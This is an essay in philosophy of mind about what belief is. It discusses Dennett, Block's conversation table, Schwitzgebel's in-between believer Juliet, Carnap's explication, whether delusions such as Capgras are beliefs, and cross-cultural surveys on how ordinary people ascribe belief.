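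Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter condition, under which beliefs and desires must unify actions that no single mechanical explanation covers. A hungry animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all of these actions and nothing else, but we can unify them by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. A thermostat fails the condition because one mechanical explanation covers everything it does. Bennett's condition fits ordinary opinion better than McCarthy's analysis does, though it needs an extra clause. It also makes an animal's status as a believer depend partly on whether physiologists could ever find a single mechanism behind all its ways of looking for food. They are very unlikely to find one in a dog or a person, but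 they might in an insect.

### Block's table of conversations

A thermostat does too little to be a convincing believer, but Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine whose behaviour is as good as anyone's. Programmers list every sensible typed conversation that a person could have in an hour and store them all in the machine. When you type something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as yours has and prints the next line. It could discuss the weather, tell jokes and refer back to what you said half an hour ago. Block says that it has the intelligence of a toaster, and that the only intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

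By Dennett's criterion, the pattern in these replies is real. Suppose the programmers chose every reply by asking what Block's imaginary Aunt Bubbles would say. An interpreter who ascribes Aunt Bubbles's beliefs and desires to the machine will predict it very well, using a description vastly shorter than the table. The machine is also simple inside, since its only operation is to match a line and print the next one. So a psychologist who wants few kinds of inner state will say that the machine has no beliefs, while an interpreter who wants a compact description will ascribe thousands to it.

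Dennett replies that nobody could build the table. Even if there were only ten sensible things to type at each of a hundred turns, it would have to cover 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and there are only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. In "True Believers" he argues more generally that the demands on a system grow explosively as it has to deal with more inputs and more kinds of behaviour. Anything that meets those demands and fits in a skull must therefore represent the world very economically. On this view, a behavioural analysis doesn't need a separate clause about what goes on inside, because no actual system could pass the test without the right sort of inner organisation.

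This is a strong argument for trusting the intentional stance as a test. If you have talked to something for an hour and it has made sense throughout, you can be sure that it isn't using Block's table. But Block was objecting to an account of what intelligence is, and for that purpose the machine only has to be conceivable. Similarly, a doctor can reliably diagnose measles from the rash, but the disease isn't the rash, even if every actual rash of that kind comes from measles. If the machine would be predictable from the intentional stance and still believe nothing, Dennett's analysis of belief is wrong, however large the machine would have to be.

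Dennett could accept that the machine would be a believer, and say that our intuitions about a device larger than the universe count for little. That seems fair for intuitions about its feelings or general character, but it is less persuasive here, because we know exactly how the machine works and its size makes no difference to how it works. A table for a two-line conversation works the same way as a table for an hour-long one, and hardly anyone would say that the short table has beliefs. It is better to conclude that a compact interpretation is very good evidence of belief, for reasons that have to do with what produces the behaviour.

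### A simple account of a complicated mind

A human brain has billions of cells, and it evolved through unplanned changes to older brains. It probably doesn't work by a few simple rules, so we have little reason to expect a simple account of belief and desire to be true of it.

The best defence of simplicity is that an account can correctly describe what a brain does without describing how the brain does it. Dennett compares the rules of good reasoning to the principles of aerodynamics. A bird's wing conforms to these principles because birds with badly shaped wings left fewer descendants, even though the principles aren't written anywhere in the bird. Similarly, evolution and learning may have led people to do roughly what they ought to do given their beliefs and desires, through an enormous number of small processes that contain no such rule. If so, the simplicity is a real feature of how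 people behave, and someone can use it to predict their behaviour well enough to make a lot of money from bets.

Statisticians provide some support for this. A long description with many adjustable parts tends to fit accidents in the data along with the pattern, so it predicts new cases badly. An observer who has seen a stranger only a few times is therefore wise to start by attributing a few ordinary beliefs and desires to them. This reason gets weaker as evidence accumulates. Someone who has been married to the commuter for thirty years can reasonably hold a much more complicated view of her.

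The best answer on the other side starts from another set of frames that Dennett printed. He began with blurred clusters of dots, then had the computer pick small windows at random and turn all the dots in each window to the majority colour. After many rounds, the frames had black bars much like those in the first set, though a nearly opposite process had produced them. Dennett uses this to show that a clean pattern doesn't need a clean process behind it, so people can have beliefs without having sentences in their heads. He suggests that language helps sharpen the pattern, since people have to put what they think into separate words.

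A critic can use the same frames to argue against Dennett. If very different processes can produce the same bars, we can learn little about the process from the bars, and sometimes we need to know about the process. A description of how someone normally behaves may be useless after she has a stroke, or in a situation unlike any she has met before. Dennett agrees that we then have to stop relying on the intentional stance and look at how the system works. But we can't tell from the brevity of a description whether we would then be learning more about her beliefs or about something else.

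The appeal to simplicity is most convincing when two interpretations lead us to expect different behaviour, because the better one will keep predicting correctly. It is weakest as a reason to prefer an analysis with fewer clauses, because a shorter definition of belief doesn't make anyone's behaviour easier to predict. Stalnaker was right to add his condition about causes, even though it makes the analysis longer, because without it the analysis would equally allow that the woman with the umbrella wanted to get wet.

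## The view that the concept should be chosen for a purpose

In "The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief" (2021), Schwitzgebel argues that where neither the facts nor ordinary usage settles what counts as belief, philosophers should choose the concept that best serves what people care about.

Schwitzgebel calls such cases "antecedently open". For example, whether a fetus or an imaginary chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence is a person depends on which of several reasonable criteria we stress, and our choice shows what we think matters about persons. He expects many open cases of belief, because minds are complicated and the usual signs of belief can conflict.

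### Juliet

Schwitzgebel had earlier described Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and is convinced that all races are equally intelligent. She argues for this sincerely and often. But on the first day of class, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes a clever remark than when a white student does, although her black students make such remarks just as often. These reactions affect her grading, and on a hiring committee she needs more evidence to recognise that a black applicant is intelligent than that a white one is. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

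Intellectualists think sincere endorsement is enough, or nearly enough, for belief, so they say that Juliet believes in equality. Tamar Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman take this view of similar people, and attribute the rest of those people's conduct to habit and association. David Hunter's view implies instead that Juliet believes black people are less intelligent but is alienated from that belief, much as a smoker may want a cigarette and wish he didn't.

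Schwitzgebel thinks endorsement isn't enough for belief, but he doesn't go as far as Hunter, because Juliet's considered opinion is part of her outlook too. He says she is in between, just as a man who is five foot eleven is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. A quick yes or no may still do in conversation. Someone predicting which side Juliet will take in a debate can say she believes in equality, and a black student advising another about her class can say she doesn't. To describe her accurately, we have to say how she acts and reacts in different circumstances.

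Darrell Rowbottom suggests that some people like Juliet change their degree of belief from one setting to the next. Schwitzgebel asks what she would then believe while mowing the lawn and thinking about other things. She can also act in both ways at once, for example by undervaluing a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion.

Sensitivity to evidence doesn't settle Juliet's case, though some other fact may. Gendler argues that it does, because beliefs change at once when the evidence changes, and only Juliet's considered opinion does that. Marley-Payne replies that what people say and how they react are both sensitive to evidence, but imperfectly. He imagines Rich, who goes on saying that there is nothing wrong with eating meat however much people tell him about slaughterhouses, but who would stop if he visited one. A baseball fielder who sees a ball in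 flight runs to the right place, even though he can't say where it will land. In a 1999 experiment by Halberstadt and Levine, basketball experts who had to analyse their reasons before predicting a result were less accurate than experts who simply predicted it. Schwitzgebel adds that Juliet's egalitarianism is part of her politics, so she might be slow to give it up if the evidence turned against it.

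### Why prefer the demanding concept?

Schwitzgebel's main argument is that philosophers should use their most important words for the most important things. "Belief" is a central term in the study of mind, action and knowledge. He thinks how Juliet generally acts, reacts and thinks matters more than what she would say on reflection, so he wants to keep "belief" for the general pattern and call what she endorses her "judgment".

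He argues that if we go by Juliet's speeches and say she believes in equality, we imply that she has what counts most and that her grading is secondary. We also narrow the subject, since most philosophers who made belief a central topic wanted to explain thought and action in general. Finally, we make it too easy for her, as for Daniel, to be satisfied with her opinions and not look at her conduct.

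This last point depends on how people would respond. Juliet might find her biased grading less troubling once she heard that she had never fully believed in equality, or she might take offence and stop listening. Schwitzgebel admits that the evidence on how best to confront people about prejudice is mixed. He also points out that people sometimes react more wisely than they speak. For example, Nancy says that her underachieving son will soon be one of his company's top salespeople, but much of her behaviour suggests that she expects less. If the demanding concept makes her more comfortable with her caution, that is a good result.

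Gendler could share Schwitzgebel's moral aims, keep the intellectualist concept, and urge people to examine their automatic reactions as well as their beliefs. Schwitzgebel has no objection to this in principle. He only guesses that philosophers will sooner pay attention to conduct if they think of it as part of belief. This is a weak point in his case, because the guess is untested and concerns the habits of one profession.

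His proposal also causes a problem in conversation. We ascribe beliefs partly to report what people would say and partly to explain what they do. A colleague who asks Juliet whether she believes that the races are equally intelligent probably wants her opinion, and the answer "kind of" would badly mislead him.

Another worry is that the demanding concept leaves no room for weakness of will. People often seem to believe that they should do something and then not do it. In *Against Intellectualism about Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2021) replies to a reader's comment by saying that someone can believe he should do what he rarely does if he doesn't just say that he should, but also feels guilty, makes serious plans to avoid temptation and asks his friends to help.

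### Carnap's four requirements

Carnap set out his method of explication in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called the old concept the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum. The first step is to say which use of the old word is meant. Someone who explicates "true", for example, may want the sense in "true sentence" rather than "true friend".

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of "planet". In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough for its gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto no longer counted as a planet, but the other eight still did.

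Carnap listed four requirements for the new concept, all of them matters of degree:

1. Similarity: it should be close enough to the old concept to do the work that people wanted the old one for.
2. Exactness: its rules of use should be clear, if possible as part of a larger system of exact concepts.
3. Fruitfulness: it should help people to state many general laws or, in logic and mathematics, theorems.
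4. Simplicity: it should be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

The new concept can differ greatly from the everyday one and still be similar enough. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains, the everyday concept of fish used to include whales, and biologists excluded them because a narrower concept was more useful in research. Simplicity matters only when we have to choose between concepts that do equally well on the other three criteria.

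The other standards for judging an analysis of belief all appear in this list. Philosophers who want an analysis to fit everyday psychology are asking for similarity, and those who want it to fit scientific psychology are asking, more or less, for fruitfulness. Carnap ranks simplicity below both, and holds that how much similarity to give up for fruitfulness depends on the purpose. But he defines fruitfulness in terms of laws and theorems. Schwitzgebel needs a broader idea of fruitfulness, because he hopes that his concept will lead people to examine their lives more closely.

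### Two definitions compared

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2002) offers its definition of belief as something like an explication. On this account, to believe something is to match the stereotype for that belief to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects. The stereotype is the cluster of dispositions that people tend to associate with the belief. No single disposition is necessary, and some failures to match are excusable, as when somebody lies.

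On a representational definition, such as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's, beliefs are stored representations that obey certain psychological laws. This concept is less similar to the everyday one, since it excludes obvious truths that a person has never stored. But a scientist might accept the difference for the sake of better laws, as biologists did when they stopped classifying whales as fish.

It is harder to say which definition is more exact. There may be a yes-or-no answer to whether Juliet has stored a representation that the races are equal, but nobody knows how to find it. The dispositional definition leaves us to judge how closely her dispositions must match those typical of the belief. Schwitzgebel says this makes the concept flexible, but he also claims precision as one of its virtues. He can answer that Carnap asked only for a new concept more exact than the old one, and that we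 can list which of the dispositions Juliet lacks.

The representational definition is more fruitful in Carnap's sense if the laws hold. The dispositional one is more useful to Juliet and her students, because it concerns things they can notice and she can try to change. The representational definition is simpler, because it mentions one kind of state, whereas no one could finish listing the dispositions in a stereotype. But in Carnap's ranking, simplicity matters only when definitions are otherwise equal, and these aren't. We can't choose between them until we know what we want the concept for.

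### Usefulness and truth

Critics may say that Schwitzgebel is wrong to argue from the good effects of a concept to a conclusion about what belief is. On their view, this is like concluding that an anxious man is healthy because he might be better off if he thought so.

He can reply that he and the intellectualists agree about every grade Juliet gives and every argument she makes. They disagree only about which of these facts should count towards belief. Carnap likewise thought that an explicatum could be better or worse for a purpose, but not correct or incorrect.

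This reply works only if the facts don't settle how to classify the case. If psychofunctionalists are right to compare belief to water, it doesn't matter what we would like the word to mean. Whether they are right is a factual question, and we can't answer it by asking which concept would do the most good. In his earlier paper, Schwitzgebel says there is no factually correct metaphysics, only better and worse ways of thinking about the world given our values and the empirical facts. Psychofunctionalists will reject that claim, but his argument about Juliet doesn't need it. It is enough if the facts about her allow more than one classification.

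### When purposes conflict

People with different purposes may need different concepts of belief. A student choosing courses wants to know how Juliet will grade. A dean deciding how much to blame her may care more about whether she has tried to change. A neuroscientist wants to know what her brain stores and when she draws on it. Schwitzgebel has no neutral way to rank these needs. He concedes that his argument rests on guesses and values that not everyone shares, and that some philosophers might have good practical reasons to use the intellectualist concept.

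The neuroscientist may be the easiest to satisfy. In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) use "belief" for certain states that carry information, but they invite readers who want to reserve the word for what people endorse on reflection to read "information" instead. Changing the word doesn't change their question about how the mind stores this information. Schwitzgebel can't give up the word so easily, because he is arguing about what deserves the importance that philosophers already attach to the word "belief".

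According to *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, a post on a philosophy blog, our intuitions in such cases track states that, like beliefs and desires, make a systematic difference to behaviour. If Juliet's bias isn't such a state, our intuitions about how much to blame her may be unreliable. The dean would then still have to work out how much to blame her after deciding what to call her state of mind.

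### Does explication change the subject?

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that philosophers who lay down rules for an exact scientific concept "change the subject" instead of solving problems about the ordinary concept. Lewis made much the same complaint about Strawman, and it seems to apply to Schwitzgebel too. If Juliet lies awake wondering whether she really believes in equality, it may not help her to learn that the answer is no in a sense of "believe" philosophers have adopted for their own reasons.

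According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so we lose only a confusion when we replace one with a clearer question. This is plausible for puzzles such as whether the sentence "This sentence is not true" is true, but less so for Juliet's question, since the answer matters to her and her students.

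Schwitzgebel's better reply is that people already use the demanding concept. Daniel is the graduate student who preaches respect for low-wage workers. Schwitzgebel imagines Daniel's grandmother asking him whether he really believes what he preaches, since he doesn't act that way, and two custodians gossiping that he doesn't think people like them deserve much respect. If we adopt the demanding concept, we keep one thing people already mean by "believe" and give up another. The demanding concept may even be what Juliet had in mind, since she already knows what she would say in a debate.

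Strawson also said that we can't show what a new concept is worth without relating it to the old one. This seems to require an exact grasp of the old concept, but we could have that and still need a new one, because people's usage can leave many cases undecided. A careful study of how people use "bald", for example, wouldn't tell us whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

### More than one concept of belief

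Pluralists think we should stop looking for a single best concept. In the simplest version, there are two kinds of belief. *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias*, another blog post, credits Keith Frankish with a proposal of this sort, in which a person called Jo has an unconscious biased belief that guides her unreflective behaviour and a conscious unbiased one that guides what she plans to do. *Belief In Psyontology (2020)* divides beliefs differently, into all-or-nothing ones and ones that come in degrees, and argues from cognitive psychology that neither kind is more fundamental. These are claims about which states people have, so psychologists could find evidence against them. A pluralist about concepts can avoid such claims by saying only that different concepts suit different purposes.

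Carnap's own work contains a good precedent. Scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis, and he came to think that they mean two things by this. Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis H before the evidence, and P(H | E) for its probability given the evidence E:

- E confirms H absolutely if P(H | E) is above some threshold, such as 0.9.
- E confirms H incrementally if P(H | E) is greater than P(H).

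Suppose a test result raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 0.01 to 0.2. The result confirms the diagnosis incrementally but not absolutely. Carl Hempel had shown that some plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap could explain this absurd result, because some of the assumptions are about absolute confirmation and others about incremental confirmation. Similarly, we can say without contradiction that Juliet judges the races to be equal but generally reacts as if they weren't.

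Schwitzgebel objects that people like Juliet don't divide neatly in two. Her bias sometimes shows in conscious judgements about particular students, and her egalitarianism shows in her immediate shock at openly racist remarks. He also thinks that if there were two kinds of belief, nobody would know which one a speaker meant by "belief" alone.

One of Schwitzgebel's blog readers proposed a more flexible pluralism, in which there are many varieties of belief and the context determines which one a speaker has in mind. Schwitzgebel was open to this, but he asked how we should decide which variety to favour, and said we should usually look to practical considerations. The reader thought the context would normally settle it. That seems right for the student choosing a course, who has one purpose and knows what it is. A hiring committee that asks whether Juliet believes in equality may want to know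 both what she will say in meetings and how she will treat applicants, and it would do better to ask two questions. Juliet's own question is harder to split, because she wants to know what sort of person she is, and both her speeches and her grading are part of the answer.

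## What the everyday concept of belief requires: thought experiments and surveys

Whether Juliet believes that the races are equal depends partly on what people ordinarily mean by "believe". Schwitzgebel thinks ordinary usage leaves her case open. Other philosophers think that anyone who understands the word can already tell whether she believes it, but they disagree about the answer. Philosophers have usually tried to settle such disputes by imagining strange cases and consulting their own intuitions. More recently, some have surveyed large numbers of people about the cases.

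### The rationality constraint

Davidson, Dennett and Lewis all held that nothing has beliefs unless it is at least minimally rational. They took this to be part of the concept of belief, not just a fact about the believers we know of. On their view, someone who says that a creature has many beliefs but isn't rational at all is misusing the word "belief", much like someone who talks of a married bachelor is misusing "bachelor".

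Smithies, Lennon and Samuels (2022), in *Delusions and Madmen*, reject this rationality constraint. They reconstruct Lewis's argument for it in five premises:

1. A theoretical term, such as "gluon" in physics, gets its meaning from the causal role that a theory describes.
2. So it is true by definition that if there are gluons, they play the gluon role.
3. Everyone implicitly knows a theory, folk psychology, and uses it to predict and explain behaviour.
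4. "Belief" is a theoretical term of folk psychology.
5. According to folk psychology, beliefs play a role that makes anyone who has them at least minimally rational.

It follows that believers are minimally rational by definition. The fifth premise is plausible because we expect the woman to take her umbrella because that is the sensible thing to do, given what she believes and wants. Lewis thought that folk psychology assumes only a "modicum" of rationality, roughly enough for our everyday predictions about people to succeed.

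Psychologists have found that people break even simple rules of logic and probability. In Peter Wason's selection task, from 1966, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides they see are marked, for example, A, B, 1 and 2. They are asked which cards they would turn over to test the claim that every card with an A has a 1 on the back. The right answer is the A and the 2, because an A behind the 2 would refute the claim. Most people leave out the 2, and many choose the 1, which can't refute the claim. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. The first can't be more probable than the second, since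 all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers.

Smithies and colleagues think these results refute only the claim that believers must be perfectly rational, which Lewis had explicitly rejected. Even psychologists with a low opinion of human reasoning agree that our rules of thumb often give sensible answers. People also do much better at Wason's task when the rule is social and they have to catch cheats.

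The results cause a different problem for Lewis, because they were surprising. If ordinary people expect better reasoning than psychologists find, the folk-psychological minimum for having beliefs may be higher than we achieve, and then none of us would have any. Lewis can appeal to his rule that a state needs to fit its role only well enough. We would then still have beliefs, but it would be harder to say how irrational a creature would have to be to have none.

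Ganapini, in *A Minimalist Threshold for Epistemically Irrational Beliefs*, proposes a more definite minimum requirement for belief. On her view, a person who notices that one of her beliefs clashes with her other attitudes will feel uncomfortable and try to remove the clash, even if unreasonably. People don't do this with things they merely imagine. She offers this as a tool for a science of belief, not as an account of what people call belief, so Lewis would need separate evidence that ordinary speakers accept it.

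### Are delusions beliefs?

People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has taken the place of someone close to them, usually a spouse or relative. People with Cotard delusion say that they are dead. Psychiatrists define delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in the light of conflicting evidence. If delusions are indeed beliefs, and are too irrational to meet even a minimal standard of rationality, the rationality constraint is false.

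Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft keep the constraint and deny that delusions are beliefs. They think that patients imagine what their delusions describe and mistake their imaginings for beliefs. Brendan Maher argued instead that delusions are reasonable responses to very odd experiences. A man with Capgras delusion may recognise his wife's face but feel none of the usual warmth. An impostor would explain that, but his brain injury would explain it far better. Some people with frontal lobe damage also lose this emotional response to familiar faces but never conclude that anyone is an impostor.

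Lisa Bortolotti accepts that delusions are beliefs and gives up the constraint. Smithies and colleagues agree that delusions are beliefs but don't think this is a reason to give up the constraint. Bortolotti calls delusions beliefs because they do much of what beliefs do: patients defend them, sometimes act on them, and draw conclusions from them. One man with Cotard delusion noticed that it was hot on a visit to South Africa and inferred that, since he was dead, he must be in hell, which was not a bad inference given his starting point.

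Bortolotti also says that delusions differ only in degree from superstition, prejudice and self-deception. If so, delusions add little to the case against the constraint. A standard strict enough to exclude delusions would probably also exclude many ordinary irrational beliefs, and we could use those to refute it without citing patients. If we loosened the standard to allow ordinary irrational beliefs, it would probably allow delusions too.

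### From one patient to a mad population

Smithies and colleagues therefore turn from actual patients to imaginary ones. They first point out that some Capgras patients are hostile to the supposed impostor, while many live with him or her contentedly and show no concern about where the real spouse has gone. Schwitzgebel would say that the contented patients are in between believing and not believing that the spouse is an impostor. Smithies and colleagues think that all the patients believe it, because they all say so with apparent sincerity and so seem to feel convinced. They conclude that being disposed to feel convinced of something when you consider it is enough for believing it. Likewise, they say that Juliet believes in equality, which is why she argues for it, but that she also has some conflicting beliefs.

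The next patient has what Smithies and colleagues call super-Capgras delusion. Whenever he considers whether his wife is an impostor, he feels utterly convinced that she is. But the conviction has no intelligible basis in evidence, and it plays no sensible part in his reasoning, actions or even speech. It may have bizarre effects, or none at all. Smithies and colleagues say that he still believes his wife is an impostor, because from his own point of view it seems plainly true.

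They then suppose that all of a man's convictions are like this. Lewis could allow for such a man, as he did for his own madman, as long as the rest of the population was normal. So they finally suppose that everyone in the population is mad in the same way, or that the man is a Martian who is the only member of his species. He feels convinced of things just as we do, but no one of his kind has beliefs that play the normal role. Lewis has to say that he believes nothing. Smithies and colleagues don't claim that such a creature is really possible, but they think we can coherently imagine that he has beliefs, and that this is enough to show that the constraint isn't part of our concept.

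They trace Lewis's error to his fourth premise. They think "belief" is one of the O-terms, which people understand before they hear the theory. They say we can know by introspection what it is like to feel convinced of something, without any theory of what convictions cause. That is why we can imagine the conviction without its usual effects.

Smithies and colleagues stress that the cases form a continuum and that any cut-off between the real patients and the imaginary ones would be arbitrary. This by itself proves little, since there is no sharp line between warm and cold water either, yet iced water isn't warm. Their better argument is that the feeling of conviction stays the same throughout the series, and that this feeling is what made the first cases beliefs. But when we decide that a real patient believes his wife is an impostor, we go by what he says, how often he says it and how he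 answers questions. We may count his speech as evidence of a feeling, or we may count it because saying what one believes is a large part of what beliefs make people do. If the second explanation is right, we lose our reason for ascribing the belief once the patient's speech no longer expresses it.

### Schwarz's reply

Wolfgang Schwarz (2022), in *On Smithies, Lennon, and Samuels on irrational belief*, fills in the details of the super-Capgras case and reaches the opposite verdict. In his version, a woman recognises her husband at once, is happy to see him, and remembers things they did together. She doesn't believe that anyone has ever been abducted, or that the man in her living room isn't the man she married. But when she considers whether an impostor has replaced her husband, she has a feeling of conviction. Schwarz imagines that she notices this feeling. He thinks she ought to find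 it weird, because the idea makes no sense to her and affects nothing she does, and that she shouldn't conclude that she believes it. On his view, she has a feeling that normally accompanies the belief, but she doesn't have the belief.

His second objection is about content. The woman has ordinary thoughts about her husband, so we can understand how her feeling could be about him. But in a population where no conviction has its normal connections with perception, reasoning or action, it is hard to see what would make anyone's feeling be about a husband or about abduction. Schwarz can vaguely see how an experience might give someone the concept of red, but not how it could give someone the concept of "my husband".

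Smithies and colleagues anticipated part of this. They say that feeling convinced of one thing differs from feeling convinced of another, and that these differences, perhaps together with causal links to the outside world, might determine what each conviction is about. They don't work out the details. The outside links may help if the mad Martian's states still have regular causes, however strange their effects. In the version where the states have none of the usual connections with perception, very little is left that could determine what they are about.

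They also ask why there couldn't be mad belief if there can be mad pain. Schwarz's worry about content suggests that a belief may need the usual connections because they give it its content, and a belief has to be the belief that something is so. A pain doesn't have to be about anything, so a man could lose all those connections and still hurt.

The two sides agree that the woman has the feeling and that it has no influence on the rest of her mind, but they disagree about whether the feeling is the belief or only a common sign of it. Smithies and colleagues still have to explain what gives an isolated feeling its content, and why she should count as believing something she would disown if she noticed the feeling. Schwarz has to explain why we usually treat a person's own report as settling what she believes, if the feeling behind the report isn't what matters most.

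A defender of Schwarz could deny that we know our beliefs by introspection as reliably as this assumes. Bongiorno (2021) describes such an argument by Mandelbaum in *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions*. If somebody asks whether you get altitude sickness, you will probably think back to your trips to the mountains and infer what you believe. But you may be forming a belief at that point rather than discovering one you already had, so the example doesn't show that introspection misses beliefs.

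Schwarz suggests that his opponents could have defended a more modest view, on which belief has no necessary connection with behaviour but does have necessary connections with other mental states. In the argument he sketches for this view, you might be wrong about whether you have hands, and even about whether your states cause the behaviour of someone with hands, but you can't be wrong about whether you believe that you have hands. So the belief can't consist in a disposition to behave in a certain way. Schwarz isn't convinced, though he finds this more persuasive than the argument from Capgras delusion. Someone who doubts that Juliet knows what she believes will reject the claim that we can't be wrong about what we believe, though the claim is more plausible for beliefs about hands than for beliefs about race and intelligence.

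### Words against actions

When philosophers' intuitions conflict like this, it makes sense to ask other people. *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions* (Rose, Buckwalter and Turri, 2014) reports five experiments with adults in the United States, recruited online and paid 30 cents for about two minutes' work. Participants read about Don, who injures his brain in a car crash and then tells his family, friends and doctors that an impostor has replaced his wife, Katherine.

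In the first experiment, 121 people considered a case in which Don either went on eating, sleeping and going to the cinema with Katherine, as many Capgras patients do, or refused to. Some participants said whether he believed that she was an impostor, and others said whether he thought so "at least on some level". Between 90% and 100% of each group said yes, and Don's actions made no detectable difference to the answers.

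In the second experiment, Don always lived with Katherine as before, but he called her an impostor either once or every day. The 202 participants rated statements about him from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The average ratings were:

| Statement about Don | He said it once | He says it every day |
|---|---|---|
| He believes she is an impostor | −0.76 | 1.54 |
| He thinks she is an impostor | 0.19 | 1.50 |
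| He believes she is his wife | 0.88 | −0.35 |
| He thinks she is his wife | 1.40 | 0.68 |

All of these averages except 0.19 and −0.35 differed reliably from zero. Rose and colleagues conclude that ordinary people give repeated assertion more weight than a long record of contrary behaviour when judging what someone believes, and that Capgras delusions are "stereotypical" beliefs. If so, philosophers who call these delusions marginal or in-between cases of belief have departed from everyday psychology.

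The experiments support the first conclusion better than the second. An average of about 1.5 is halfway between "somewhat agree" and "agree", which is weak agreement for a stereotypical case. Participants in the first experiment also had to answer yes or no, so they couldn't say that Don was in between. In the fourth experiment, 137 people chose between saying that Don "actually believes" and that he "just imagines"; 63% chose belief and more than a third chose imagining.

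In the fifth experiment, 120 people read about Don, who told his boss that the boss was a foreign spy. Don had either a delusional disorder or a passion for mystery novels, and he again said it either once or every day. On a scale from 1 to 7, daily repetition raised agreement that he believed it from 3.53 to 5.43 for the delusional Don and from 3.37 to 4.27 for the novel reader. People took about eleven seconds to answer in both cases. Since people are slower to classify unusual examples, Rose and colleagues take this as evidence that delusions aren't unusual beliefs. But a man who loves mystery novels and therefore tells his boss every day that the boss is a spy isn't a usual example of a believer either. Somebody who says it will rain and takes an umbrella would be a better comparison.

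Because the story leaves out Don's desires, it is also unclear how strongly his actions count against his belief. The experimenters describe a real patient who told his doctor that the man who looked like his father was a nice guy but wasn't his father. If Don finds the supposed impostor pleasant and doesn't much want to find his wife, it makes sense for him to go on having dinner with her. To find out whether people give more weight to what Don says than to what he does, experimenters would have to tell them what he wants as well.

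### Twenty-two countries

Americans who answer surveys online might have an unusual concept of belief. In *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, Rose, Machery and colleagues gave Don's story to 5,788 people in 22 countries and 17 languages, including Bedouin in Israel and Nasa people in Colombia. After they removed those who misunderstood the story, 91% said that Don believed Katherine was an impostor in the version where he avoided her, and 80% said he did in the version where he lived with her as before. In the second version, a clear majority said he did almost everywhere. The exceptions were Iran, where opinion was almost evenly split, and Guangzhou in China, where the majority was too small to rule out chance.

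The team suggests that people everywhere look first at what a person sincerely says, and look at other behaviour only if he has said nothing or may be insincere. If everyone followed this rule, the percentages for the two versions would have been the same. They differed by 11 points, so Don's actions changed the answer for at least one person in nine. The difference was 34 points in Guangzhou and 27 in Mongolia. The researchers accept that a minority may not follow the rule.

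The earlier American experiment is also evidence against a strict version of the rule. When Don called Katherine an impostor only once and then lived with her as before, people on average denied that he believed it. A defender of the rule can reasonably reply that a single remark is poor evidence of what Don thinks now, or of whether he meant it. But that implies that listeners use the rest of his conduct to decide whether his words count. The researchers checked sincerity only informally, by asking 25 English speakers, who all thought that Don probably meant what he said, and by asking some of their research partners about other languages.

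Translation is a further difficulty. Some linguists, such as Anna Wierzbicka, hold that every language has a word for knowing but that many have none for believing. If they are right, people surveyed in different languages may have answered different questions. The researchers reply that they used standard translations and that these linguists' demands are too strict. They add that even if the linguists are right, the surveys found something common to all the places where people do have the concept.

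The surveys support Smithies and colleagues on the real Capgras cases, including those in which the patient lives contentedly with his wife, but they don't support the later steps of the argument. Don talks about the impostor all the time, whereas the super-Capgras patient's conviction doesn't affect what he says in any sensible way, so people who judge by words have no reason to ascribe the belief to him.

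### Knowing, thinking and believing

In a play by Eugene O'Neill, a sea captain has sent out a ship that another crew saw floating upside down three years ago. His son says that the captain knows this but won't believe it, because he couldn't go on living if he did. Most philosophers would say the son is speaking loosely, because they think you can't know something without believing it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (2011), quote the lines to challenge that view, and give five cases of their own in which, they argue, a person knows something but doesn't clearly believe it.

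*Experimental Philosophy* describes a similar case in which Tim has plenty of evidence that his wife, Diane, is cheating on him but tells himself she isn't. The blog post *What 'believing' usually is* reports that people were much more inclined to say that Tim knows about the affair than that he believes it. In *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)*, Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2013) added four studies, which they take as further evidence that many people allow for knowledge without belief. They explain the results by saying that belief, unlike knowledge, requires mental assent, and Tim has the information but hasn't assented to it. This is close to the view that belief involves a feeling of conviction, but it makes assent necessary for belief. Smithies and colleagues need conviction to be sufficient for belief, which surveys about Tim can't show.

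Buckwalter, Rose and Turri give a different explanation in *Belief Through Thick and Thin* (2015). They distinguish thin belief, which requires only that a person take something to be true and store it as information, from thick belief, which involves some further commitment, such as endorsing it or caring about it. Tim has the thin belief that Diane is cheating but not the thick one. If philosophers mean thin belief when they say that knowledge requires belief, and ordinary people mean thick belief when they say that Tim doesn't believe Diane is cheating, both could be right.

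In the experiments about Don, people were generally more willing to say that he "thinks" something than that he "believes" it, which might reflect the same distinction. In the third experiment, 55 people each rated both possibilities. Those asked what Don thinks tended to agree both that he thinks Katherine is an impostor (1.63) and that he thinks she is his wife (0.70). Those asked what he believes tended to agree that he believes she is an impostor (0.96), but not that he believes she is his wife (−0.50). So the evidence that ordinary people accept contradictory beliefs comes mainly from questions that used the word "thinks".

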